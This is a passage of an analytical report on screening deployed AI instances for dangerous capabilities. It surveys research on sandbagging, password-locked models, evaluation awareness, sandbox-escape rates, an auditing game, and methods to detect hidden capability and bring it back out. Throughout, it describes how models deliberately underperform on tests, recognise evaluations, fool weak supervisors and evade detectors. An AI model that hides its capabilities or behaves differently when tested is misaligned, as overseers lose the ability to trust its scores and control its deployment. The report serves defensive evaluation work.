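More recent work suggests that the effect of such cues depends on the task. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* found that models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they meant to underperform on a programming task but then produced correct code. The paper attributes this to the need for code to be valid and to run, which makes it harder to underperform on purpose. If so, a screen for hacking ability may be harder to evade when it uses programming tasks rather than questions about hacking. However, this finding concerns models that respond to cues about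 consequences, and a user can still get code that doesn't work by asking for it.

*Propensities Please* (October 2026) has a cleaner comparison. The model takes a plainly harmless test, and in one condition a note presents the test as a proxy for a dangerous-capability assessment. The tasks are harmless in both conditions, so a lower score with the note would be hard to attribute to harder questions. But the system prompt also tells the model that a high score would lead to its modification and that it should therefore underperform covertly. Like the first experiments two years earlier, this design gives the model both a reason to underperform and a plan for doing so.

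### Models trained to underperform

Training can build the habit of holding down a test score into a model's weights, so that an operator who reads the prompt finds no instruction to do so. *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (2026) used small adapters to make open-weight models do worse at school mathematics problems when a marker of an audit was present, while keeping their normal accuracy when it was absent. Greenblatt and colleagues' *password-locked* models, from 2024, work the other way round, hiding a capability unless a particular string appears in the prompt.

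The researchers made these models, so they could confirm that the ability was still there. Taylor and colleagues could do the same with the models they built for their auditing game. An operator has no independent record of what a customer's instance can do to compare with its test score.

### Models that underperform unprompted

For models that hold back without being instructed to, told of a consequence or specially trained to do so, the evidence is mainly warnings from developers and changes in other kinds of behaviour. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued partly from its models' limited ability to reason without showing it and to carry out long software tasks, and included a subsection on whether sandbagging could distort that picture. Sandbagging would directly undermine any argument that, like this one, offers low scores as reassurance.

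In September, Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reported that Anthropic, in its 2026 Risk Report, considers it possible that humans could instruct a model to do temporarily worse on dangerous-capability assessments, or that a model could choose to. A misaligned model might do so to improve its chances of deployment or to reduce the monitoring it faces. These possibilities match the two kinds of evader in the fleet, but an operator can't use them to estimate how many of either to expect.

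### How often models recognise a test

Anthropic's concern rests partly on *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Developers usually measure it by counting how often a model mentions in its written reasoning that it might be in a test, and these counts have been rising. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 did this significantly more than earlier models. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports a Neo Research finding that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also tell when they are being evaluated.

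OpenAI has said that models' ability to detect tests grows with each generation, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Stronger models more easily notice inconsistent replies from simulated tools, synthetic data, and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular behaviour, so a test that seemed realistic to one generation may not convince the next. Developers have tried to avoid this problem by basing tests on real use. The method in *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, for example, starts with anonymised conversations from a recent deployment. OpenAI warns that models can recognise even these simulations if the tool replies are inconsistent.

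Counting how often a model says it suspects a test is a rough measure. *Evaluation Awareness*, in its notes on Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that such comments were about 30% more common than with Claude Opus 4.6. It attributes the rise more to an increase in refusals, and a change in how the model worded them, than to a large change in how the model reasoned about tests. Clear cases came mainly from extreme scenarios and from scenarios that signalled a test, such as those in which the model was told it was being assessed for sandbagging.

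The count can also be too low, because a model may recognise a test without writing that down. According to Kumari, Anthropic accepts that its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported from the UK AI Security Institute's testing that many of the properties that let overseers catch an AI agent's misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated. Monitors rely partly on a model's written reasoning. If that reasoning becomes less informative, a model may mention fewer suspicions of being tested without having fewer.

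### What recognition does to behaviour

The most detailed evidence comes from safety tests, which measure how a model behaves rather than what it can do. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six OpenAI models in a test and in similar situations from real use. The test measured whether a coding agent respected warnings it came across, and the real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. According to Infobae, the models wrote that they were being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

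All six models did worse when they thought they were being graded, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, probably because many of them misread the test. Models succeeded in 61.3% of runs where they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% of runs where they thought it was about resisting *prompt injection* (text planted to hijack an agent). In the latter runs, they presumably mistook the warning for the planted text and ignored it.

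These figures alone don't show that the guess caused the behaviour, so Hsu and Arnesen also varied what they told the models. Telling them only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Naming the correct objective changed the success rate substantially, and naming a wrong one changed it substantially in the opposite direction. The study covered six models and matched tests to real cases only approximately, but the result suggests that a model's belief about what a test measures affects its behaviour more than its awareness of being tested. This is a problem for capability screens, because questions about computer intrusion or pathogens make the purpose of the test fairly plain.

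A small experiment on Claude suggests that recognising a test affects newer models more. The pseudonymous forum writer peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put models in an environment that tempted them to cheat, with and without a sentence identifying it as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the sentence, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. This may not contradict OpenAI's finding that telling models about a test changes little, because the added sentence also hinted at what the benchmark measured, and Fable 5.2 may have been reacting to that. The work took a couple of days and covers a single environment, and peralice describes it as very tentative.

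More direct evidence comes from changing a model's internals. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an experiment in Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the experimenters suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content, the model voiced much less suspicion of being tested and misbehaved more. The talk points out that this is what one would expect if the features had been causing the good behaviour. OpenAI also says that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations.

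Recognising a test doesn't explain every good result, however. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed test environment that the model usually had to escape to complete its task. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Mythos 5.2 is unusually suspicious of tests, so part of the improvement could have come from recognising this one. But Claude Opus 5.5, which voices suspicion less often, scored 3.3%, so a model doesn't seem to need Mythos 5.2's degree of suspicion to achieve a rate that low.

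### Why selective underperformance needs recognition

To do badly on a screen and well for its user, an instance needs some way to tell the two situations apart. Without one, it must either show its ability in both and risk a flag, or hide it in both and be useless to the user for the dangerous task. An evader that relies on spotting the screen is no more likely to succeed than to spot the screen.

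The recognition rates from OpenAI's safety test give a rough idea of the scale. Suppose the 60 evaders in the fleet escape flagging by underperforming whenever they recognise the screen, and otherwise face the ordinary 90% chance of being flagged. If they recognise it 57% of the time, effective sensitivity is 0.9 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.57), or about 59%. If they recognise it 83.7% of the time, sensitivity falls to about 45%. On the same figures, they would also mistake real work for a test and hold back in roughly 5% to 24% of jobs, which a user could probably tolerate. These rates describe coding agents in a single safety test, and a capability screen could be more or less recognisable.

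A model can recognise that it is being tested and still do its best, as people usually do in exams. The OpenAI models behaved no differently when told only that they were in an evaluation, and Fable 5.1 barely changed. A rising rate of recognition therefore increases the amount of evasion that is possible if models choose to hold back, but it doesn't show that any of them do.

A password-locked model does not need to recognise a test to underperform on it. It is weak by default and performs well only when given the password, so it would still score low even if an operator made the screen indistinguishable from ordinary use. A realistic screen is therefore a better defence against a model that sandbags of its own accord than against a user who has password-locked an instance.

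### Whether a short screen is easier to recognise

The answer probably depends on who does the recognising. This is an inference from how the two kinds of test are built, not a measured comparison.

A model with no earlier knowledge of the tests would probably recognise the full test more easily than the screen. A short question about chemistry could come from any student. A long task with simulated tools, files and people gives the model more chances to notice something that doesn't fit, which is the kind of clue OpenAI describes. If every question or step had a 2% chance of giving the test away, the model would recognise a screen of 20 questions about a third of the time and a full test of 200 steps about 98% of the time. But it might recognise the full test too late, after doing most of a difficult task well.

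A user, or an instance with a memory, can probably hold down a score more easily on the screen than on the full test. Every instance gets the same screening questions at intervals, so a user with several instances can see them many times, and an instance that stores its past work may store the questions too. Few instances take the full test, so there are fewer chances to learn what it looks like. Standard questions keep the screen cheap and its scores comparable, but they also let users and instances become familiar with it.

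### The objection that the models were following instructions

*Lessons from a Chimp* compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. Early reports were enthusiastic, and one chimpanzee learned to use 132 signs. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded the sessions with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting the right signs without realising it. Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute see similar weaknesses in the AI research, including a reliance on anecdotes and a lack of proper control conditions. They judge that many of the methods used so far can't support strong claims either way about whether current systems scheme, though they don't dismiss the risk.

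The distinction between ability and propensity weakens much of the sandbagging evidence. Both 2024 experiments can be explained by language models' tendency to follow the text in front of them, even when it contains conflicting aims. On this reading, the experiments are evidence that models follow instructions, but little evidence of what a model would do without such prompting.

The objection is a good one when the suspected evader is a model acting on its own. It is much weaker when a user has shaped the instance, because the user can give the same kind of instruction that the researchers gave. The operator then needs to know whether the user and the model can together produce a false score, and the instructed experiments test that directly. The finding that better instruction-followers are more susceptible makes the operator's problem worse, because following instructions well is a large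 part of what customers pay for.

The experiments justify treating a high *q* as realistic for shaped instances, at least on multiple-choice questions, but they don't provide an estimate of *e* for either kind of evader. Estimating *e* for models would require tests with no planted motive. For users, *e* depends on how many want the dangerous capability and expect the operator to restrict it.

### From base models to instances with memories

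In the sandbagging experiments, a prompt or the model's weights caused it to underperform, whereas in an adapted instance the cause may be a memory built up over months. The prompt results should apply fairly well to memory, because a memory entry reaches the model as text in its input, much as a system prompt does. Zhao and colleagues also found that records of harmless tasks made agents more willing to carry out harmful ones, which shows that memory can change how a model behaves on a test while its weights stay the same.

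The size of the effect is less certain. An instance usually retrieves only the few memory entries that seem relevant to its task, so an instruction in memory would matter only if the screen's questions caused the instance to retrieve it. Questions on the dangerous subject might well do that. A long record of ordinary work could also dilute the instruction, or it could make the screen stand out more. Researchers could measure the effect by giving the same screen to an instance with and without its memory, and checking separately that the capability was present both times.

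The results for trained models apply only to instances whose users can change the weights. These users include anyone running an open-weight model and customers of fine-tuning services. Other users can use only instructions, memory and tools.

Researchers and developers set up every case of deliberate underperformance described here. The experiments show that a customer could do the same, but not how many do. Counting known cases would not settle this either, because the count would leave out users who were never caught.

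## Whether hidden capability can be recovered or detected

Fully testing the instances that passed the screen helps only as far as the full test can bring out the capability an evader is hiding. In the evaded fleet, fully testing all 9,469 of these instances would find 64 capable ones if the test worked on all 60 evaders, 34 if it worked on half of them, and 4 if it worked on none.

Testers can respond by trying to detect whether a model is underperforming on purpose (sandbagging), or by trying to elicit its full ability, which doesn't require knowing whether it was sandbagging. Detection can fail by missing a model that is sandbagging or by flagging a model that isn't. Elicitation fails only if the model is still underperforming at the end.

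An operator who wants to know which instances have a dangerous capability mainly needs elicitation. Detection is still useful because, as the AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* points out, sandbagging could be a sign of other deceptive behaviour. An operator who wants to ban a user for shaping an instance also needs some evidence that the low score was deliberate.

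### The auditing game

Taylor and colleagues tried both approaches in a contest between two teams of three or four people. The red team prepared five models and chose the tests, which covered reasoning puzzles, programming, graduate-level science, computer-security exercises and noughts and crosses. The blue team had to identify which models were sandbagging and on which tests, without knowing how the red team had made the models. It could compare each one with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model it knew to be honest, but could not compare the five with each other.

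Both sandbaggers were password-locked, and each had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on at least one test with its password than without it. The honest models had to stay within 5 points of the models they came from. The red team could give odd habits to any of the five models to confuse the blue team. To win, the blue team had to put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for each sandbagger and 50% or less for each honest model, with evidence that a referee could follow.

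After a practice round, the blue team spent 160 person-hours on the models without training them. It then had 80 more hours in which it could also train them on up to sixteen correct solutions per test. Its estimates of the probability of sandbagging were:

| Model | What it was | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on security exercises only, with odd phrasing | 93% | 49% |
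| Baobab | Honest, with the same odd phrasing | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, but switched languages while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest small model, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the blue team was right only about Oak, and it named Cedar as the one model fit to deploy. In the second, it was right about Cedar and Maple but cleared Oak. It did worse than coin-tossing in both phases. Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated its percentages because the rules rewarded confident verdicts. The game shows that a determined opponent can defeat detection, but one blue team and five models are too few to estimate how often that would happen.

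### Ten methods and their results

The researchers tried ten methods. They tested three (probes trained on sandbagging, adding noise to the weights, and sparse autoencoders) only after the game, when they already knew which models were sandbagging. A good result for one of these three is weaker evidence that it would work when nobody knows whether a model is sandbagging.

| Method | Access needed | Result |
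|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Answers | Missed Cedar and cast suspicion on honest models |
| Trying different prompts | Answers | Raised some honest models' scores more than Cedar's |
| Having the model write the user's side of a conversation | Answers | Sandbaggers gave themselves away no more than honest models |
| Probes trained on deception | Internal activations | Pointed to Cedar, but odd phrasing caused false alarms |
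| Probes trained on sandbagging | Internal activations | About as useful, and also missed Oak |
| Adding noise to the weights | Weights | Small, inconsistent gains |
| Sparse autoencoders | Internal activations | Some suspicious features, but no clear verdict |
| Training on a solution from the same test | Permission to train | Recovered both sandbaggers' abilities, but also raised some honest scores |
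| Training on a solution from another test | Permission to train | Worked on Cedar but not on Oak |
| Training the model not to refuse | Permission to train | No gains, and most scores fell |

Transcripts were little help because Cedar made the kind of mistakes a weaker model makes. The blue team also found ordinary incompetence suspicious. Yew was the team's own honest reference model with extra layers that did nothing, yet the team thought it was almost certainly a sandbagger because it seemed too weak for its apparent size. An AI agent that the team used to read transcripts found Baobab's score of 49.9% on the science questions suspicious because it was so close to half. A fleet with thousands of harmless instances would make many more innocent mistakes that could be misread as sandbagging.

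Prompting had similar problems. The team tried sixteen system prompts, along with worked examples, and looked for surprising jumps in score. Some prompts, such as Bible verses, had nothing to do with the tests, but irrelevant prompts sometimes helped honest models too. Different models also responded to different prompts, so the reference model was a poor guide to how much an honest model should gain. Prompting raised Oak's score on the security exercises by 8 points, which led the team to correctly suspect Oak, but they were equally suspicious of honest models.

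The team would have done better in the first phase if it had trusted its deception probes. A *probe* is a simple classifier that reads a model's *activations*, the numbers the model computes internally while processing text. The team trained its probes on true and false statements that each model made while playing an honest or a dishonest character. Cedar's probe scores were high across many tests, and the researchers later found that they fell when Cedar received its password. But double negatives also triggered the probes, which caused false alarms on Baobab, and Oak's probe gave no useful signal. Nobody could explain why, in noughts and crosses, the probes indicated more deception when Cedar played correctly than when it blundered.

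A *sparse autoencoder* breaks activations down into features that people can interpret more easily. On Cedar and Oak, some of the most active features concerned programming errors, hedging and refusal. But the red team made both sandbaggers from an ordinary model, and that model's most active feature during the tests concerned refusal, even though it refused nothing. A blue team could easily have mistaken this for a sign of sandbagging.

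### Why one correct solution was enough

For each model and test, the blue team chose a task the model had struggled with and took a stronger model's successful solution to it. The team trained the model repeatedly on that single solution and kept the version that gained the most. This always raised Cedar above the score it reached with its password. The team ran out of time to try the method on the security exercises, but the researchers later found that it would have raised Oak's score there by about 35 points.

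A solution to one question contains far too little information to teach a model graduate physics or programming, so the ability was most likely still in the weights and the training only had to remove the behaviour that hid it. Removing that behaviour may be unusually easy in a password-locked model. Taylor and colleagues warn that a model that underperforms because of its own reasoning or goals might resist, for example by performing well whenever it recognises training and underperforming elsewhere.

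Honest models can also have abilities that they don't fully show. A model may set out its reasoning badly or misuse a tool, and a good example can correct that. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, and the honest reference model gained 10 on some of the reasoning puzzles. In noughts and crosses, the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves in the example. Most models' scores rose to nearly 100%. Choosing the best of several trained versions by their scores on the same test would also tend to favour lucky results.

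A gain after training doesn't show that the model was hiding anything, and the size of the gain can also mislead. Training raised Oak's score by about 35 points, but its password raised it by only 13. Using the method as a detector requires a threshold for how large a gain counts as proof of sandbagging, and no threshold is safe because honest models also gain from training.

These false alarms matter less to an operator who only wants to know what an instance can do. If one good example can raise an honest instance to a dangerous level, its user might do the same with an example of their own, so the operator has reason to restrict the instance. A false alarm still matters if the example gave away the answer, as it did in noughts and crosses. Testers can guard against this by measuring the gain on fresh tasks that need different solutions.

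The example also has to come from the right kind of task. Training Cedar on a science solution raised its score on the security exercises by 17 points and its score in noughts and crosses by 41. The same approach did not work on Oak, which held back only on security. In one case, training on a reasoning puzzle raised Oak's reasoning score by 7 points but did not change its security score. A shaped instance that performs well at everything except the dangerous subject would resemble Oak, so the testers would need a correct solution to a dangerous task to train it on.

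Testers can write a demonstration of perfect performance for a security exercise with a known answer, but the AI Security Institute doubts that they could do so for open-ended work, such as planning a long research project.

### Training with weaker supervisors

Ryd and colleagues studied what testers can do when they can't supply good solutions themselves. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally* reports that they trained gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to give plausible wrong answers up to 90% of the time when its system prompt told it to. A blue team tried to recover the model's real ability on olympiad mathematics, science questions and programming problems. It had ten verified answers and two weaker models as supervisors, GPT-4o-mini and the much weaker Llama 3.1-8B. The red team knew how the blue team would train the model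 and could prepare for it, which should make the results conservative.

The blue team first tried *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model to imitate given answers. Imitating GPT-4o-mini's answers recovered 85% to 94% of the model's full performance, but imitating Llama 3.1-8B's recovered only 40% on the mathematics problems. Training on just ten verified answers recovered 83% to 99%, even though ten answers can't teach much mathematics. The model also recovered most of its ability from a supervisor less capable than itself. Both results support the explanation that training breaks a habit.

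*Reinforcement learning* almost always failed by itself. In this method, a model tries answers and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. When a weak supervisor gave the rewards, the model learned to write wrong answers that the supervisor found convincing. Its rewards went up but its accuracy did not, and nearly every run on olympiad mathematics gained nothing. Using the ten verified answers for the rewards didn't help either, because the model kept to its wrong answers and hardly ever tried a correct one that training could strengthen.

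Combining imitation with reinforcement learning worked much better. A round of imitation made the model try correct answers again, which reinforcement learning could then strengthen. The combination recovered 88% to 99% of full performance, even with Llama 3.1-8B as the only supervisor. It also worked on a version of the model that had already learned to fool its supervisor.

Recovery depended heavily on whether the model could tell training from deployment. When Ryd and colleagues gave the model cues to distinguish the two in a further experiment, recovery with the weakest supervisor fell from 88% to 36% on mathematics and from 99% to 60% on science. In some runs, reinforcement learning undid part of the gains from imitation, because the model learned to answer correctly in training and kept its ability to sandbag afterwards. A full test that counted an instance as capable at half of full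 performance would now miss this model on mathematics but still catch it on science. Models' growing awareness of being evaluated therefore threatens elicitation as well as the screen.

The conditions were also artificial in that each task took a single short step and the researchers had trained the sandbagging in, so it may have been shallower than a habit that a model developed by itself. But an operator testing for a known danger will often have more help than this blue team did. Ten verified solutions per subject is a modest requirement, and with those the simplest method did well without any supervisor.

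### Checks that might fit inside the screen

Training a copy of every instance would be too expensive for a first-phase test. Several cheaper checks look for signs of sandbagging in the answers or the weights.

**Scoring below chance.** Psychologists who suspect a patient of faking memory loss sometimes use a test with two possible answers per question. Someone who remembers nothing will get about half right by guessing, so a score well below half suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, tried this on three small models with ten-option questions, where guessing gives 10%. Cacioli told each model to underperform deliberately and gave it 500 questions in each of four subjects. None of the 12 scores was below chance, and the lowest was 15.6%.

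Two of the three models largely did not follow the instruction to underperform, partly because they did not interpret it as telling them to avoid right answers. When Cacioli told them to pick the least likely answer instead, their scores fell as low as 2.4%, so they were able to avoid right answers.

Checking for below-chance scores requires only the model's answers and the scores the operator already has. It works badly on short tests with many options per question. On a screen of 20 ten-option questions, an honest instance that guesses throughout has a 12% chance of getting none right, so even a score of zero is weak evidence of deliberate failure. With two options per question, the chance is about one in a million. A more basic weakness is that an evader doesn't need to score below chance, because a score just under the screen's threshold is enough.

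Llama-3-8B, the third of Cacioli's models, sandbagged by favouring certain answer positions, which could make the sandbagging detectable. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* measured how evenly each model spread its answers over the ten letters, using *normalised entropy*, which is 1 for a perfectly even spread and 0 if the model always picks the same letter. Llama-3-8B scored 0.972 when answering honestly and 0.681 when told to underperform. Reordering the options barely changed which letters it chose. Its accuracy was 72.1% when the right answer was at E, its favourite position, and 4.3% when it was at A.

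This check also costs almost nothing to run and needs only the answers, but it requires a longer test than most screens would offer. If an honest instance spread 20 answers at random over ten letters, its normalised entropy would average about 0.89, below the study's own cut-off of 0.90. Nobody knows the false-alarm rate on honest models under unusual prompts. The method has worked on one small model, and a more capable one that chose its wrong answers by their content would not leave this pattern.

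**Consistency.** A model that can answer a question should give the same answer when the surrounding text changes. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) put a neutral sentence on the same topic before each question and compared 30 answers to the original with 30 answers to the altered versions. They measured how well consistency separated right answers from wrong ones by *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher consistency score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Averaged over 16 models, the AUC was 0.917 on arithmetic problems but only 0.597 on high-school statistics. Rewording the question, the more familiar check, gave 0.841 and 0.547.

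Wu and colleagues studied correctness and did not set out to find sandbagging. Honest mistakes are often inconsistent too, so a fleet-wide check would flag many instances that were not sandbagging. An evader that always gave the same wrong answer would look reliable. The check needs access only to answers, but it takes 60 per question. If that raised the cost of a screen 60-fold, from 1% to 60% of a full test, screening 10,000 instances would cost as much as 6,000 full tests. With the 585 follow-ups in the original fleet, the operator would save 34% of the cost of fully testing every instance, down from 93%.

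**Noise in the weights.** Small random changes to a model's weights usually make it perform worse. If the model is sandbagging, they may disrupt its tendency to underperform before they seriously damage its underlying ability, so its score can rise. Taylor and colleagues divided each model's best accuracy at any noise level by its accuracy without noise. This ratio averaged 1.094 on tests where models were sandbagging and 1.038 on tests where they were not. It was about 2 for models that had only been told to underperform.

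With those averages, a model that normally scores 40% would rise to 43.8% if it was sandbagging and to 41.5% if it wasn't. On a 100-question test, chance commonly moves a score by 5 points, so an operator could learn very little about a single instance. The method also needs the weights and many repeated runs at different noise levels, which makes it expensive.

Any check an operator uses may become less accurate as evaders adapt. In *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack*, a text-based detector's AUC fell from 0.978 to 0.560 after the researchers adapted the tested model twice.

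### Auditing agents for fine-tuned models

An operator that offers fine-tuning can see the customer's training data and compare the fine-tuned model with the original, so it has more evidence than the model's answers alone. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave this evidence to an AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4. The agent could read the data, question both models, run a set of 330 harmful requests and write its own code. It then scored the fine-tuning job's risk from 0 to 10.

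The researchers tested the agent on eight models with harmful fine-tuning and five with harmless fine-tuning, auditing each one 20 times. Content filters that checked training examples one at a time had found nothing wrong with the harmful models' training data. Many of these models also looked fairly safe on the standard set of harmful requests, and answered harmfully only when a request came in a particular form. The agent had an advantage because it could often infer that form from the training data and use it for its own harmful requests.

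With every tool available, the agent caught the harmful fine-tuning in 56.2% of audits at a false-alarm rate of 1%. At the same rate, it caught 23.1% when it could only read the data, 19.4% when it could only run the standard requests, and 1.4% when it could only question the models. But when the threshold was set high enough to avoid every false alarm, the agent caught only 6.2% with all the tools, compared with 45.3% with a smaller set. With the extra tools, it had found real but unintended weaknesses in some of the harmless models, which raised their risk scores.

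If the same rates held in the evaded fleet, and users had shaped all 60 evaders by fine-tuning, auditing every passed instance would flag about 34 evaders and 94 harmless instances. About one flag in four would be correct, compared with one capable instance in 148 among all passed instances. That would be a large improvement, but the 1% false-alarm rate comes from 100 audits of five models. One false alarm in 100 is compatible with a true rate of 5%, which would mean 470 false alarms in the fleet. Moreover, Egler and colleagues were looking for models that had become willing to help with harmful requests. Fine-tuning an instance to hide a capability might leave different or fewer traces in the training data.

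The method is less helpful when an instance has changed only through use, because there is no training set for an agent to read. An agent could read the instance's stored memories and instructions in much the same way, but Egler and colleagues did not test that.

### What fits in the screen and what belongs in the full test

The checks on below-chance scores and answer positions add little work to the screen, because they reuse answers the operator has already collected. They are reasonable extra grounds for flagging an instance if the screen has enough questions. Passing them should never count in an instance's favour, since a competent evader would pass both. The checks can also raise false alarms, and each additional percentage point of these among the 9,405 harmless instances that passed the screen means 94 more full tests.

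Checking consistency on every question costs too much for the screen, and having an auditing agent examine every instance at every round probably does too. But fine-tuned weights stay the same until the next training job, and many instances may share one adapter, so the operator could audit each job once and apply the result to every instance that uses the resulting adapter.

The full test should include training on correct solutions, followed by reinforcement learning if testers can judge the answers. Testers should train a copy of the model and then delete it, since the training may leave the copy readier to use the dangerous ability. They also need solutions for each dangerous subject, in case the instance is as selective as Oak. Probes can add to the evidence but shouldn't decide the result, and adding noise to the weights adds little once testers can train the model.

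Not every tester can fine-tune a model or inspect its activations. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. Black-box access covers only questions and answers, grey-box access adds some internal numbers, and white-box access includes activations and fine-tuning. Outside evaluators often get only black-box access. They may also get very little time. According to the paper, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. An operator that rents a model from a developer may also have only black-box access, which would limit it to the methods that did worst in the auditing game.

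Labour is the other constraint. The blue team spent 240 person-hours on five models, or 48 hours each. At that rate, the 585 full tests in the original fleet would take about 28,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for 15 people. Operators would therefore have to automate most of the work. Training on a known solution is well suited to automation because the steps are the same for every instance.

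The operator might need less training when instances share their weights and differ only in memory and instructions. It could train one copy of the shared weights on the correct solutions, then test that copy with each instance's memory and instructions loaded. Ryd and colleagues' results give some reason to think this could work, since training overcame their model's instruction to underperform, which also came from its system prompt. The memory and tools would have to stay in place during the test because the dangerous capability may depend on them. But they may also contain cues that let the instance recognise a test, and the trained copy could then start underperforming again.

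## Full tests for a random sample of instances that passed

In the evaded fleet, 64 of the 9,469 instances that passed the screen are capable, and the screen's results don't distinguish them from the rest. If the full test can recover at least some hidden ability, the operator can still learn about them by fully testing a random sample of the passed instances. This works however the evaders got past the screen.

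### Drawing and weighting the sample

Before running the screen, the operator fixes the probability that each instance will get a full test if it passes. The probabilities can differ between instances, but none can be zero. After the screen, the operator first saves a copy of every passed instance, because a user who noticed that an instance had been chosen could delete or alter it. The operator then draws the sample with a random-number generator and fully tests the copies drawn. The testers shouldn't swap an instance that is hard to test for an easier one, because the recorded probabilities would then be wrong.

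The analyst then weights each result by the inverse of its selection probability. If an instance had a 1 in 20 chance of selection and turns out to be capable, it counts as 20. This is *inverse-probability weighting*, and the resulting estimate of a total is named after Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson, who published it in 1952:

estimated number missed = Σ *yᵢ*/*πᵢ*.

The sum runs over the sampled instances, *yᵢ* is 1 if the full test finds instance *i* capable and 0 if not, and *πᵢ* is its selection probability.

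Medical researchers use the same design to save on expensive measurements. Lumley (2019), in *Two-phase sampling*, gives the example of a cohort of 10,000 people in which 203 fall ill. The researchers measure all 203, who each have a weight of 1, and 488 of the 9,797 others, who each have a weight of about 20. An operator who fully tests all 531 flagged instances and 440 of the 9,469 that passed similarly uses weights of 1 and about 21.5. Lumley advises that researchers may choose people in any way, provided that everyone has a chance of selection and the analysis uses the known selection probabilities.

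### Why gaming the screen doesn't bias the estimate

A capable instance enters the sample with probability *πᵢ* and then adds 1/*πᵢ* to the total, so on average it adds exactly 1. This is true whether it passed by accident, by sandbagging or because a user shaped it, so we don't have to estimate how many instances evade or how often they succeed. Random sampling also ensures that results are missing at random, which the standard correction for verification bias requires.

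An analyst can also use predictions without trusting them. Alonzo and Pepe compared several ways of estimating prevalence in two-phase studies and preferred a *semiparametric efficient* method, which combines predictions with weighting. For the fleet, the analyst would predict each passed instance's chance of being capable, add up the predictions, and correct the total with the weighted errors found in the sample. Suppose the predictions add up to 4 missed instances, spread evenly over the fleet, which implies about 0.2 finds in a sample of 440. If the full test finds 3, the error is 2.8, which scales up to about 61, and the corrected total is about 65. The estimate is right on average even if the predictions are bad, because the analyst knows the selection probabilities, and good predictions make it more precise.

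The operator loses this protection if it chooses instances because they look suspicious. *Confidence in the dynamic spread of epidemics under biased sampling conditions* calculates how many tests would find a given number of infected people, and multiplies the number infected by a factor *B* because people with symptoms are more likely to be tested. Evaders who keep their activity ordinary are less likely to be chosen, so for them *B* is below 1. If each evader is a fifth as likely to be chosen as other passed instances, the operator would need about 1,760 full tests for a 95% chance of finding a capable instance, compared with about 440 under random selection.

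The evader can still influence the result of the full test. If the operator tests some groups of instances more than others, the evader may also be able to influence which group it belongs to.

### Detecting, measuring and containing evasion

The chance that 440 random draws all miss the 64 capable instances is about (1 − 64/9,469)^440, or 5%, so the operator has a 95% chance of finding at least one. This formula treats the draws as independent, but the operator never tests the same instance twice, so about 430 draws would be enough. The 440 tests bring the whole procedure from the equivalent of 631 full tests to 1,071, still 89% less than fully testing every instance.

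Finding one capable instance doesn't prove that anything evaded the screen, because an operator who believes the screen catches 90% of capable instances expects it to have missed 4 by accident. The table compares what 440 tests would find if the screen had missed 64 capable instances and if it had missed 4.

| Capable instances found | Chance if 64 were missed | Chance if 4 were missed | Estimated number missed |
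|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 83% | 0 |
| 1 | 15% | 16% | 22 |
| 2 | 23% | 1% | 43 |
| 3 | 23% | Below 0.1% | 65 |
| 4 or more | 35% | Close to 0% | 86 or more |

A single find is about equally likely in both cases, so the count alone barely helps to tell them apart. The operator would have to examine the instance for signs of deliberate underperformance or draw a larger sample. Two finds would be very hard to explain as accidents. A sample of this size from the evaded fleet has about an 80% chance of producing at least two, and raising that chance to 95% would take about 680 tests.

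Measuring the extent of the evasion takes much more work. The standard error of the estimated number missed is

*N*√(*p*(1 − *p*)(1 − *n*/*N*)/*n*),

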